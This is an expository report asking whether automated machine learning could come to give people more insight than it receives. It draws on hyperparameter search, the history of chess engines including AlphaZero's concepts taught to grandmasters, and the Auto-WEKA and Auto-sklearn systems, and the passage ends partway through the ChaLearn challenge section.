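# Will automated machine learning come to give more insight than it receives from its human designers?

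## The question and how it can be measured

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. *AutonoML* (Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys, 2020) illustrates this with a straight line, y = ax + b, which starts with arbitrary values, say a = 1 and b = 0. During training, someone supplies pairs of x and y, and a fitting procedure computes the line closest to them and changes the values to, say, a = 2 and b = 5. The model can then predict y for an x that nobody has measured. A neural network works the same way but has millions of adjustable numbers, or many more, instead of two.

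When computers first took over training in the 1950s, the change seemed large enough to give machine learning its name. People kept the work around training, and a good part of that work is choosing hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must fix before training starts because training does not adjust them. Examples include the number of layers in a network and the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model's numbers.

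Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the problem in one line. Let A(λ) be a learning algorithm with settings λ, and let M measure how well the trained result performs. The task is to find the λ that gives the best value of

f(λ) = M(A(λ)).

Computing f even once is slow, because each λ requires a whole training run. In an example from Franceschi and colleagues, a single run of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on a small set of pictures took more than two hours on a rented machine. There is usually no formula for f either, so a search has to proceed by trying values of λ.

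Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses a program to run these trials and make other choices, such as how to process the data and which kind of model to use. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) defines the field similarly, as the automatic selection of the parts of a machine learning pipeline by search. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) divide such a search into three parts in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of programs that design neural networks. Their division also fits AutoML generally. The search space is the set of designs the system may consider. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next design to try. Evaluation, which they call performance estimation, is the procedure that scores each design.

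A 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues, described by Franceschi and colleagues, shows all three on a small scale. The task was to decide whether an Amazon review of an electronics product was favourable. The model was logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence from the words. Its search space had seven settings: the shortest and longest runs of words to count, how to weight the counts, whether to drop common words like "the", the type and strength of a penalty on large weights, and when to stop training. Five are choices from a list and allow 72 combinations. The other two vary continuously, so nobody could try every combination.

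A search strategy for such a space can be very crude. Random search, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, draws settings independently until the budget runs out and keeps the best. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials because it predicts f from the trials so far and uses that prediction to choose the next one. Evaluation means training the classifier with the chosen settings and counting how many unseen reviews it classifies correctly. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for a convolutional neural network, a much more elaborate model, and 92.22% for the best network in the comparison.

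A program that tries thousands of designs will find a few that score well by luck. Researchers usually guard against this by splitting the data. They use training data to set the model's parameters, validation data to compare candidates, and test data to evaluate the finalist. A student practicum, *Natural Language Processing* (2026), requires that this last step be a held-out test, meaning that the test set stays frozen until the end, is used only once, and never informs another round of search.

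The program in the reviews example did a lot of tedious work well, but people thought of sorting reviews, chose the seven settings and decided to maximise accuracy.

### The question as Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys put it

Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, asked whether this division of labour would last. They drew an analogy with chess, where programs had gone from relying on human expertise to giving grandmasters new ideas, and asked whether AutoML would likewise come to "produce more insight on how to solve an ML task" than it takes in. Read literally, the question compares future output with what systems received in 2022, which is a fixed threshold. The harder and more interesting version compares the insight each system produces with the insight that went into it, so both amounts can change.

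They qualified the analogy in a footnote. Some AutoML systems already used the approach of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Their example is AlphaD3M, which assembles machine learning pipelines. But they wrote that the two cases are not equivalent, because automation in chess is far ahead of automation across an entire machine learning application.

The word "entire" matters because an application involves much more than finding a model. Khuat and colleagues divide the work into five stages and judge whether people would still have to take part in each one. They do this for three situations: the practice of 2022, a future where systems handle any well-defined problem alone, and a further future where systems also cope with open-ended surroundings.

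| Stage | What it involves | People needed in 2022 | Well-defined problems fully automated | Open-ended surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation and context understanding | Turning a practical aim into a task with data and a criterion of success | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Data engineering | Cleaning data, filling gaps, building useful features | Yes | No | No |
| Model development | Choosing models and hyperparameters | Yes | No | No |
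| Deployment | Putting the model to use | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Tracking performance and updating the model | Yes | No | No |

Automation began in the third row, with hyperparameters, and spread outwards. In 2022 it had barely reached the first row, formulation, which Khuat and colleagues expected to be the "last bastion" of necessary human involvement. The fourth column follows partly from how they define that future, with everything after formulation running automatically. Their reasons for putting formulation last are more persuasive. A computer has no obvious reason to convert a date into a day of the week, but people know from working life that behaviour is different on Sundays. They also describe a Xerox model of how long employees would stay, which found that those with long commutes tended to leave sooner. Although the statistics were sound, managers removed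 the variable because the office was in a wealthy area and commuting distance was a proxy for income.

Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar view in *AutoML to Date and Beyond* by going through a data scientist's job task by task. Formulating the prediction task was manual and often slow, with the data scientist and the subject-matter expert going back and forth over what to predict and whether the data existed. The last step, summarising the findings and recommending what to do with them, was also mostly manual. The AutoML systems of the time worked on tasks between these two stages.

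### Three kinds of guidance

What a system receives from people is harder to list than it looks, because some of it arrives long before anyone presses a button.

The simplest kind of human help is specific to the task. For example, an analyst looks at the data and tells the program to try only a certain range of settings. The helper does not need to know any machine learning. In a study of intensive-care patients that Khuat and colleagues describe, a model sorted patients into groups using simple rules. Clinicians then rated each group's risk of dying relative to the patients as a whole, and the researchers built a final model that penalised the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most.

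Humans also design the system's search space, score and search strategy. Khuat and colleagues mostly leave this work out because they study how people interact with a finished system and do not count building it as an interaction, though they grant that every such system keeps a basic structure that somebody designed. That is reasonable for their purpose, but for the question of insight it would hide most of what the system receives from humans, since a program that runs without an operator may still owe its success to whoever chose its options. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge about what works makes the search space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the system from finding anything beyond current human knowledge.

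The remaining kind is inherited knowledge. A system can reuse results from past experiments, which is called meta-learning. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025) reports that using such results to select the promising regions of a search space cut the running time of random search by up to 89% without a significant loss in predictive performance. A language model, a program trained to predict text, inherits much more. Its training data includes textbooks, working code and other writing about machine learning, so a research assistant built on one starts with much of the field's published advice.

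Removing an input to see what it contributed is called an ablation, and some of these kinds of guidance are easier to remove than others. Help on a particular task is easy to remove, because the experimenter can run the system again without it. A search space can't be removed entirely, because the system needs something to search. The experimenter can only replace a carefully chosen space with a wider or cruder one, and the result depends on which replacement they choose. Removing human writing from a language model would mean training a different model.

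### A good solution and an insight

AutoML can produce a good result without producing insight. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* points out that AutoML methods look for the settings with which a model does best in one run. That objective does not reward findings that people could use again.

In the product review example, the seven values that suited electronics reviews are a solution, and they may be useless for film reviews. The finding that a very simple classifier can match a neural network when carefully tuned is an insight, because a researcher could use it to save money on the next problem. The search produced the evidence, but Yogatama and colleagues drew the lesson by comparing the tuned classifier with the networks.

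*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a paper on chess, offers a usable definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. To make the definition testable, the paper requires that a concept can be passed to another agent, human or machine, and help that agent solve a task.

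The researchers ran the test on a student model, an early, weaker version of AlphaZero, before trying it on grandmasters. They measured how often the student chose the same move as the finished program on positions that exemplified a concept. They then trained it on other positions of the same type and measured again on positions it had not seen. Since any practice might help, they also trained comparison students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on concept positions improved much more on the concept, and somewhat more on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that self-play would have needed 10,000 to 100,000 passes to reach.

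Schut and colleagues counted an answer as right when it matched AlphaZero's move, which is sensible when the teacher is far stronger than the student. A machine learning version of the study would not need to trust the teacher, because a held-out test can show whether the next model the student builds is any better.

Khuat and colleagues guessed at what such lessons might look like in AutoML. For example, people could learn something about an organisation's surveys if a system kept discarding the features those surveys were designed to collect. They also raised the objection that people may have no reason to learn tricks the system can store and reuse by itself, but replied that the system will not be perfect. People may spot patterns it misses or simplify a complicated result, and what they learn can improve how they formulate the next problem. They thought the field was too young for anyone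 to know how often AutoML would teach people anything.

### Two working measures

Comparing the insight that goes into automated machine learning with the insight that comes out requires numbers for both. This report introduces the two measures below, which are not standard in the field.

Guidance received = the system's score with the human input − its score without it, at equal budget.

Insight given = a learner's score on new tasks after studying the system's output − the learner's score before.

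The budget is whatever the search consumes, in trials, hours or money. It must be equal with and without human advice, because a system denied advice will often reach the same result by running more trials. The learner can be a person or another program. As in the chess experiment, a comparison learner who spends the same time on something else shows how much of the gain comes from practice alone.

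In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AutoML system builds classifiers for ten tables of customer records, with 100 training runs for each table. Its average accuracy on held-out tests is 78% without help and 84% when an expert who has looked at the data narrows its search space, so the guidance it receives is 6 points. Analysts about as skilled as that expert then build classifiers by hand for ten new tables of the same sort and average 74%. After a week studying the records of the system's search, they average 77% on ten more tables of equal difficulty, so the insight it gives is 3 points. A comparison group that spent the week practising gained 1 point, so perhaps only 2 of the 3 points came from the system. Both figures are below the 6 points of guidance it received.

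If the budget rises to 10,000 runs per table, the system reaches 85% with the expert and 84% without, because it has time to find most of what the expert would have told it. Guidance received falls to 1 point. If its records are as instructive as before, the same kind of system now gives more than it receives, even though nobody has learned anything extra. Because the verdict can change with the budget, it means very little unless the budget is stated.

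Guidance can also be negative, when the expert's advice steers the search away from the best designs. A system with guidance of minus 1 and insight of zero would pass the test even though nobody learned anything from it, so the comparison is only worth making when insight is above zero.

Insight given and insight received can be compared only when both are measured on comparable tasks. A six-point gain in accuracy on customer records cannot be subtracted from an improvement at chess. Even on a single scale, equal gains can differ in importance. Going from 74% to 77% accuracy removes about 12% of the errors, while going from 96% to 99% removes 75%. Gains also depend on the learner's skill. A beginner may gain ten points from output that would be no help to an expert, so the analysts in the example had to be as skilled as the person whose advice the system received. An experiment that measures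 only one of the two quantities can show that a system needed a lot of help, or that somebody learned from it, but not which quantity was larger.

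## Chess programs, from hand-written rules to self-taught play

For thirty years, people put more and more chess knowledge into their programs, and then they began to leave it out. Mac Hack, which played its first tournament in 1967, had about fifty rules of thumb. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions by more than 8,000 features. AlphaZero received little beyond the rules of chess in 2017, and its successor MuZero planned its moves without even those. Khuat and colleagues likened the AutoML systems that recommended models before the 2010s to Mac Hack, and the hyperparameter searches of the 2010s to Deep Blue.

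### From fifty rules to eight thousand features

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and accomplished chess player, wrote Mac Hack after looking at an earlier student program and deciding he could do better. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he added fifty heuristics, or rules of thumb, from his own knowledge of the game. Mac Hack earned a rating of 1400, about the level of a good high-school player.

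The strongest chess programs of the following decades had two main parts. An evaluation function turns a position into a number, and a search looks ahead through moves and replies for the line that leads to the best number. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how this worked in Stockfish, an open-source program that won a leading computer championship in 2016. Its evaluation was a weighted sum:

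v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Here, s is the position. Each φ measures something that a person considered important, such as king safety or pawn structure. Each w is a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The search assumes that each side always chooses its best-scoring move, and it skips any branch that cannot change the result. More hand-written rules determine which lines it searches more deeply. A prepared book supplies the opening moves, and precomputed tables supply perfect play once only about six pieces remain.

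IBM's Deep Blue had a similar design and far more computing power. Its first version lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team considered the search good enough and spent most of their time before the May 1997 rematch on the evaluation function, raising the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They wrote some of the new features to fix faults they had seen in the Kasparov games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The new version searched 126 million positions a second on average and won 3.5–2.5. Khuat and colleagues point out that grandmasters also adjusted the program between games.

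An earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, gives some idea of how much one feature could matter. A draw is much more likely in an endgame where each side has a single bishop and the bishops stand on opposite colours. The machine's chips could not recognise this situation, so the team added the check in software, along with some similar ones. Campbell and colleagues write that the patch slowed the machine and caused many oddities in its search, but they thought the missing knowledge was important enough to accept both.

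### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero has no hand-written features. Its neural network takes a position s and returns p, a probability for every possible move, and v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, so at first both outputs are useless.

A method called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's guesses. During training, it simulates 800 continuations from the current position and keeps a tree of the positions it has visited. At each point in a simulation, it favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions on average. Afterwards, the number of visits to each possible move determines a new set of probabilities, π. Because π comes from looking ahead, it is usually a better guide than p.

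Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%. The search tries it a few times and the resulting positions turn out well, so it keeps returning to the move. By the end, the sacrifice has received 500 of the 800 visits, which makes its probability in π 62.5%. Training will then push the network's 5% towards that figure.

The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position in the game becomes a training example, with π and z as the correct answers. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

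l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in the forecast. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when p matches π. The third penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The updated network plays the next games, and its better guesses improve the search, which supplies better answers for the next round of training.

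Silver and colleagues trained the chess version of AlphaZero for nine hours, and it played 44 million games in that time. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from making better choices about which positions to examine.

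The match does not show what Stockfish's hand-written knowledge was worth, because the two programs differed in almost everything, including their hardware. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero allow a slightly closer comparison. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), AlphaGo needed some hand-made features, as well as human games for its first training. AlphaGo Zero used neither and played better. DeepMind changed other parts of the design at the same time, so this improvement does not show that the human guidance made AlphaGo worse.

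Through self-play, AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. During training it came to play each of the twelve most common human openings frequently, though nobody had shown it any of them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network and found many close matches to human chess concepts. A program that can play 44 million games has little need to be taught such things, though the same advice might have helped a great deal if it could play only a few thousand.

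### What people still designed

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero received no knowledge of chess except the rules, with some small exceptions. They arranged the network's inputs and outputs as grids to match the board. They used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add when the program explores. They stopped very long games and counted them as draws.

They tested one of these choices by replacing the grid of possible moves with a plain list. Training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical, so in this case the human design saved some training time but added almost no strength.

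The larger choices people made were about machine learning: a deep neural network, Monte Carlo tree search, the self-play scheme, the loss function and a schedule for lowering the learning rate. Combining the network with this search was a bold choice for chess, because earlier evidence was against both. The strongest programs had used a different search, alpha-beta, for at least forty years. Chess programs with traditional Monte Carlo search had been much weaker, and those that used neural networks inside alpha-beta had not matched programs with fast hand-written evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that the combination worked because Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so the network's occasional bad misjudgments tend to cancel. Alpha-beta can carry the worst of these errors up to the final decision.

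MuZero removed one more input, the rules that AlphaZero's search used to work out what position follows each move and whether the game is over. MuZero's search instead uses a learned model that predicts the reward, the likely moves and the expected result. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains, MuZero uses the real game only when it makes an actual move. Somebody still had to program that game, including the part that decides who has won.

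### Automatic tuning in AlphaGo

DeepMind had used AutoML in the ordinary sense on AlphaGo, the ancestor of AlphaZero that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had many search settings that nobody knew how to choose well. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) first tried changing one setting at a time. For each value they played 1,000 games against a fixed version of the program, which took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

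The AlphaGo team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which needed only 50 games per candidate because its predictions allowed for the noise in such a small sample. In two rounds of development before the Lee Sedol match, the tuned program won 63.2% and 64.4% of its games against the same version with the old settings. The team also tuned how AlphaGo divided its thinking time over a game, and this version won 66.5% of games against one that spent 30 seconds on every move.

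The best values were very different from those the team had found by hand. The right value for one setting often depended on the others, so a person adjusting settings one at a time, or in some cases even two at a time, could not have found the best values.

The team also learned something about designing a Go program from the tuning. AlphaGo judged a position by combining a neural network's forecast with the result of a roll-out, a quick simulated game played to the end. As the design matured, the optimiser gave more and more weight to the network. The team eventually abandoned roll-outs, and AlphaGo Zero did not use them. An automated search over settings therefore changed how people designed the next machine learning system, which is close to what Khuat and colleagues asked about. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Chen and colleagues do not report how much stronger this change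 alone made AlphaGo Zero.

People had to work to extract such lessons. The team built a tool to plot how each setting affected the win rate. When they let the mix of network and roll-out vary over the game, the plots showed that the successful formulas all gave the two nearly equal weight around move 150, even when they differed elsewhere. This matched the team's observation that AlphaGo's games against itself usually reached their turning point between moves 150 and 200. They rewrote the formula around move 150, and two settings that had been hard to tune together became independent.

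AlphaZero benefited from this work too. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's search settings came from Bayesian optimisation. They reused those settings in AlphaZero for all three games, without tuning them for each one.

### When people stopped making engines stronger

Between 2005 and 2008, players in a series of large "freestyle" tournaments could use any computer help they liked during a game. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by these human-computer teams with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. When he ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's first choice, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. The teams were slightly behind the computers when he ranked by average error size.

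The size of errors is probably the better guide to strength, since a player can often miss the best move and lose little by it. But many of the computers that did well on this measure had played with more thinking time than the teams. Regan had done an earlier version of the study with a program called Rybka 3, and he repeated it because many of the teams had used older versions of Rybka, which could have biased the result. People may well still have been adding something in 2008, but comparing separate events cannot show how much.

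According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the human partner usually just decided which program to trust when two disagreed, and engines have for years been too strong for this to help. A newer system makes that kind of choice automatically. It starts with AlphaZero and combines it with others, for up to ten programs in all, each trained for a different strategy. The combined system plays better than AlphaZero alone.

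People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where they have far more time to think and may use engines. Jon Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), argues from his own games that a hard-working person could see further than the engines of the time. In one game, a published book recommended castling, and engines favoured it because it won a pawn. But it led to an endgame with bishops on opposite colours, a certain draw because Black could set up a blockade. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. In a 2017 game he prepared a move that at first seemed to lose a piece. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played something else.

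Both wins came before neural networks transformed the engines available to the public. Edwards's example from the world championship final that began in 2020, a drawn game, is less encouraging. He had a four-step plan to force his opponent's pawns forward, and the second step alone took 37 moves. He believed he could have forced the third, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty.

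Results at the top suggest that such plans now rarely succeed. Edwards once won a tournament with nine more wins than losses, but he won the world title with only two more, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win. People may still be contributing ideas, because good play by both sides may lead to a draw whether a person or a program thought of it. But if human ideas still made a large difference, some players would win more often than others. Edwards sees long manoeuvres in blocked positions as perhaps the main hope left for human players.

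Human judgement is now almost worthless for choosing a move, but people still make engines stronger between games. Volunteers propose changes to Stockfish, and a shared testing system plays the changed version against the current one, often for many thousands of games, before the maintainers accept the change. In AutoML terms, people provide the search strategy by deciding what to try next, and computers do the evaluation.

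### Teaching four grandmasters

Human players were learning from these programs well before anyone measured it. Khuat and colleagues mention that strong players reconsidered pushing the pawn at the edge of the board because programs did it so often. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that Go players also study AlphaGo's games to learn from them. But players who browse a program's games tend to notice what resembles ideas they already have.

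In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero without relying on human labels. This is the published version of the study cited earlier for its definition of a concept as knowledge that one agent can pass to another. The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't.

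Inside the network, every position becomes a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, u, and treated the product u·z as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. To find u, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line it rejected, and solved

minimise ‖u‖₁ subject to u·z⁺ₜ ≥ u·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The condition picks out something that is at least as present throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The quantity ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in u, and making it small leaves most of them at zero, which helps to keep out irrelevant information.

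This produced many candidates, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know and could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's representation of human games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of the rest. The novelty test is reasonable, but it compares concepts with what people have played, and grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

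Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four. They first solved about four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell them what the concepts were, and divided the puzzles at random between the first and last stages.

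| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it before the lesson and two of four after.

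Together the four went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%), so AlphaZero's insight accounts for a gain of up to 22 percentage points on puzzles of this kind. AlphaZero had learned almost no chess strategy from people, so even a small real gain would mean that it gave people more strategy than it received. Its designers also contributed their knowledge of networks and search, but no experiment has measured that contribution and AlphaZero's chess insight on the same scale.

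The gain may not be entirely genuine. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Those changes add up to eleven extra puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 when calculated in the usual way across concepts. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the published error implies.

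A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. No grandmaster spent the same time studying ordinary puzzles, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from practice. The players may also have learned only that the answers would be strange, and so rejected natural moves in the final stage. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. That seems plausible, but the first grandmaster's jump from zero to five is also what one would expect from someone who had just learned what kind of answer to look for.

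Later work supports the idea that strong programs use knowledge unlike ours, though it did not repeat the teaching experiment. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. A larger teaching study would be hard to arrange because few people play at world championship level, and Schut and colleagues think weaker players might need a different kind of lesson.

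## Auto-sklearn and automated model selection for tables of data

A program that builds models for tables of data faces a new problem with every table. A method that works well on a table of bank customers can fail badly on a table of gene measurements. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, ran 39 standard classification methods with default settings on 21 datasets, and no method did well on all of them. On one dataset, the best method misclassified 4.93% of the test cases and the worst misclassified 99.24%.

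### Choosing a method and its settings together

A person might pick a method first and tune it afterwards. The trouble is that a method that looks poor with its default settings may be the best one after tuning. Thornton and colleagues therefore treated both choices as one problem, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH:

(A\*, λ\*) = arg min over Aⱼ ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λⱼ of (1/k) Σᵢ L(Aⱼ, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ)

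𝒜 is the list of available learning algorithms, and Aⱼ is one of them. Λⱼ is the set of settings that Aⱼ allows, and λ is one choice from that set. Each of the k splits, numbered i = 1 to k, divides the data into training rows Tᵢ and validation rows Vᵢ. L is the algorithm's error on Vᵢ after training on Tᵢ, so the sum divided by k is the average error. "Arg min" means the choice that makes this average smallest, and A\* and λ\* are the algorithm and settings chosen.

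Their program, Auto-WEKA, treats the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the top of a tree. Settings further down matter only if the program has chosen the branch above them. For example, the number of layers matters only if it has chosen a neural network. The search space came from WEKA, a free collection of machine learning methods, and had 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each, there would be more than 10⁴⁷ combinations.

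Auto-WEKA searches this space by Bayesian optimisation, and the more successful of its two versions makes its predictions with a random forest, a large group of decision trees. For an untried design, the average of the trees' predictions gives an expected error μ, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty σ. If c is the lowest error found so far, the expected improvement is

EI = σ[uΦ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c − μ)/σ,

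and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The program tries the design with the highest EI, adds the result to its records and updates the forest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lowest error so far is 18%. Design A has a predicted error of 17.5% with an uncertainty of 0.5, and design B has a predicted error of 20% with an uncertainty of 4. The formula gives 0.54 for A and 0.79 for B, so the program tries B. B will probably be worse than the current best, but it could turn out to be much better, while A can improve on the current best only slightly. The program also picks every second design at random, in case the forest's predictions are misleading.

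Thornton and colleagues compared Auto-WEKA with a random search over WEKA's basic methods, which used more than three times as much computing on average. Auto-WEKA had the lower validation error on 20 of the 21 datasets. Its lead was smaller on held-out test data. There it beat both the random search and the best untuned method on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. Part of its validation gain had come from overfitting the validation data. Overfitting was less of a problem with more data, and Auto-WEKA was the best method on all 11 of the largest datasets.

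### How Auto-sklearn works

In *Auto-sklearn* (2019), Feurer, Klein and colleagues describe a system they first published in 2015. It uses scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and chooses among 15 classifiers and 18 ways of preparing the data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. It adds one step before Bayesian optimisation and another after it.

Before Bayesian optimisation begins, Auto-sklearn uses results from earlier searches to choose starting points. Its developers ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best pipeline, meaning the full combination of data preparation, classifier and settings. They also described each dataset by 38 numbers, such as how many rows and classes it has and how skewed the values in its columns are. When a user supplies a new table, Auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers, finds the 25 stored datasets with the most similar descriptions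 and tries their pipelines first. Bayesian optimisation then continues from those 25 results.

An ordinary search trains hundreds of models and keeps only the best, though many of the others are almost as good and make different mistakes. Auto-sklearn keeps the others too and, after the search, builds an ensemble from them, a group of models that vote. It starts with an empty group and makes 50 additions, each time adding the model that most reduces the group's validation error. The same model can be added repeatedly, so one added 20 times has 40% of the vote. Feurer and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of setting each model's weight, but these fitted the validation data too closely.

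| Part of the system | What people supplied | What a search supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | The classifiers, the preparation methods, the range of each setting and a list of forbidden slow combinations | Nothing |
| Starting points | The 140 datasets, the 38 descriptive numbers and the rule for similarity | The best pipeline for each past dataset |
| Bayesian optimisation | The prediction method and the limits on time and memory | The choice of each new trial |
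| Ensemble | The rule for adding models and the size of 50 | Which models enter and how often |

The top row of the table limits the rows below it. Without its two extra steps, Auto-sklearn beat Auto-WEKA on six of the 21 datasets, tied on 12 and lost on three. On those three, more than half of Auto-WEKA's runs selected a kind of pruned decision tree that scikit-learn did not have, so more searching would not have helped Auto-sklearn.

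Feurer and colleagues also tested the system with and without the starting points, and with and without the ensemble, on all 140 datasets, with an hour of processor time per run. To keep the test fair, they never let the system use the stored pipeline for the dataset it was working on. The starting points improved its rank throughout the hour, beginning with the first pipeline it tried. The benefit was largest at the start, and on some datasets the version without starting points caught up, as one would expect if past knowledge mainly saves time.

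Some of this benefit came from earlier searches, which had found the stored pipelines, so not all of it counts as human guidance. The measure of insight introduced earlier allows the learner to be another program, so by that measure the 139 earlier searches gave insight to the next one. It is unclear how much they helped, because the comparison reports average ranks rather than points of accuracy.

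### Programs and people in the ChaLearn challenge

ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine learning competitions, held a public contest in automated machine learning from December 2014 to May 2016, and more than 600 people took part. *Analysis of the AutoML Challenge Series 2015–2018* (Guyon, Sun-Hosoya and colleagues, 2019) describes six rounds with 30 datasets in total, drawn from fields such as medicine, ecology and finance. The organisers converted text, speech and video into columns of numbers beforehand, and hid what nearly all the datasets were about so that nobody could use knowledge of the subject.

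Most rounds had two contests on the same five datasets. In the blind test, participants' programs ran without human help on data the participants had never seen, usually with 20 minutes per dataset. A "Tweakathon" followed and lasted months. In it, participants could adjust their methods by hand and run them on their own computers for as long as they liked.

The University of Freiburg's Auto-sklearn team won three of the five blind tests and three of the five manual contests. Its average scores in three rounds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, show how much it improved between the two phases.

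| Round | Blind test | After the manual phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

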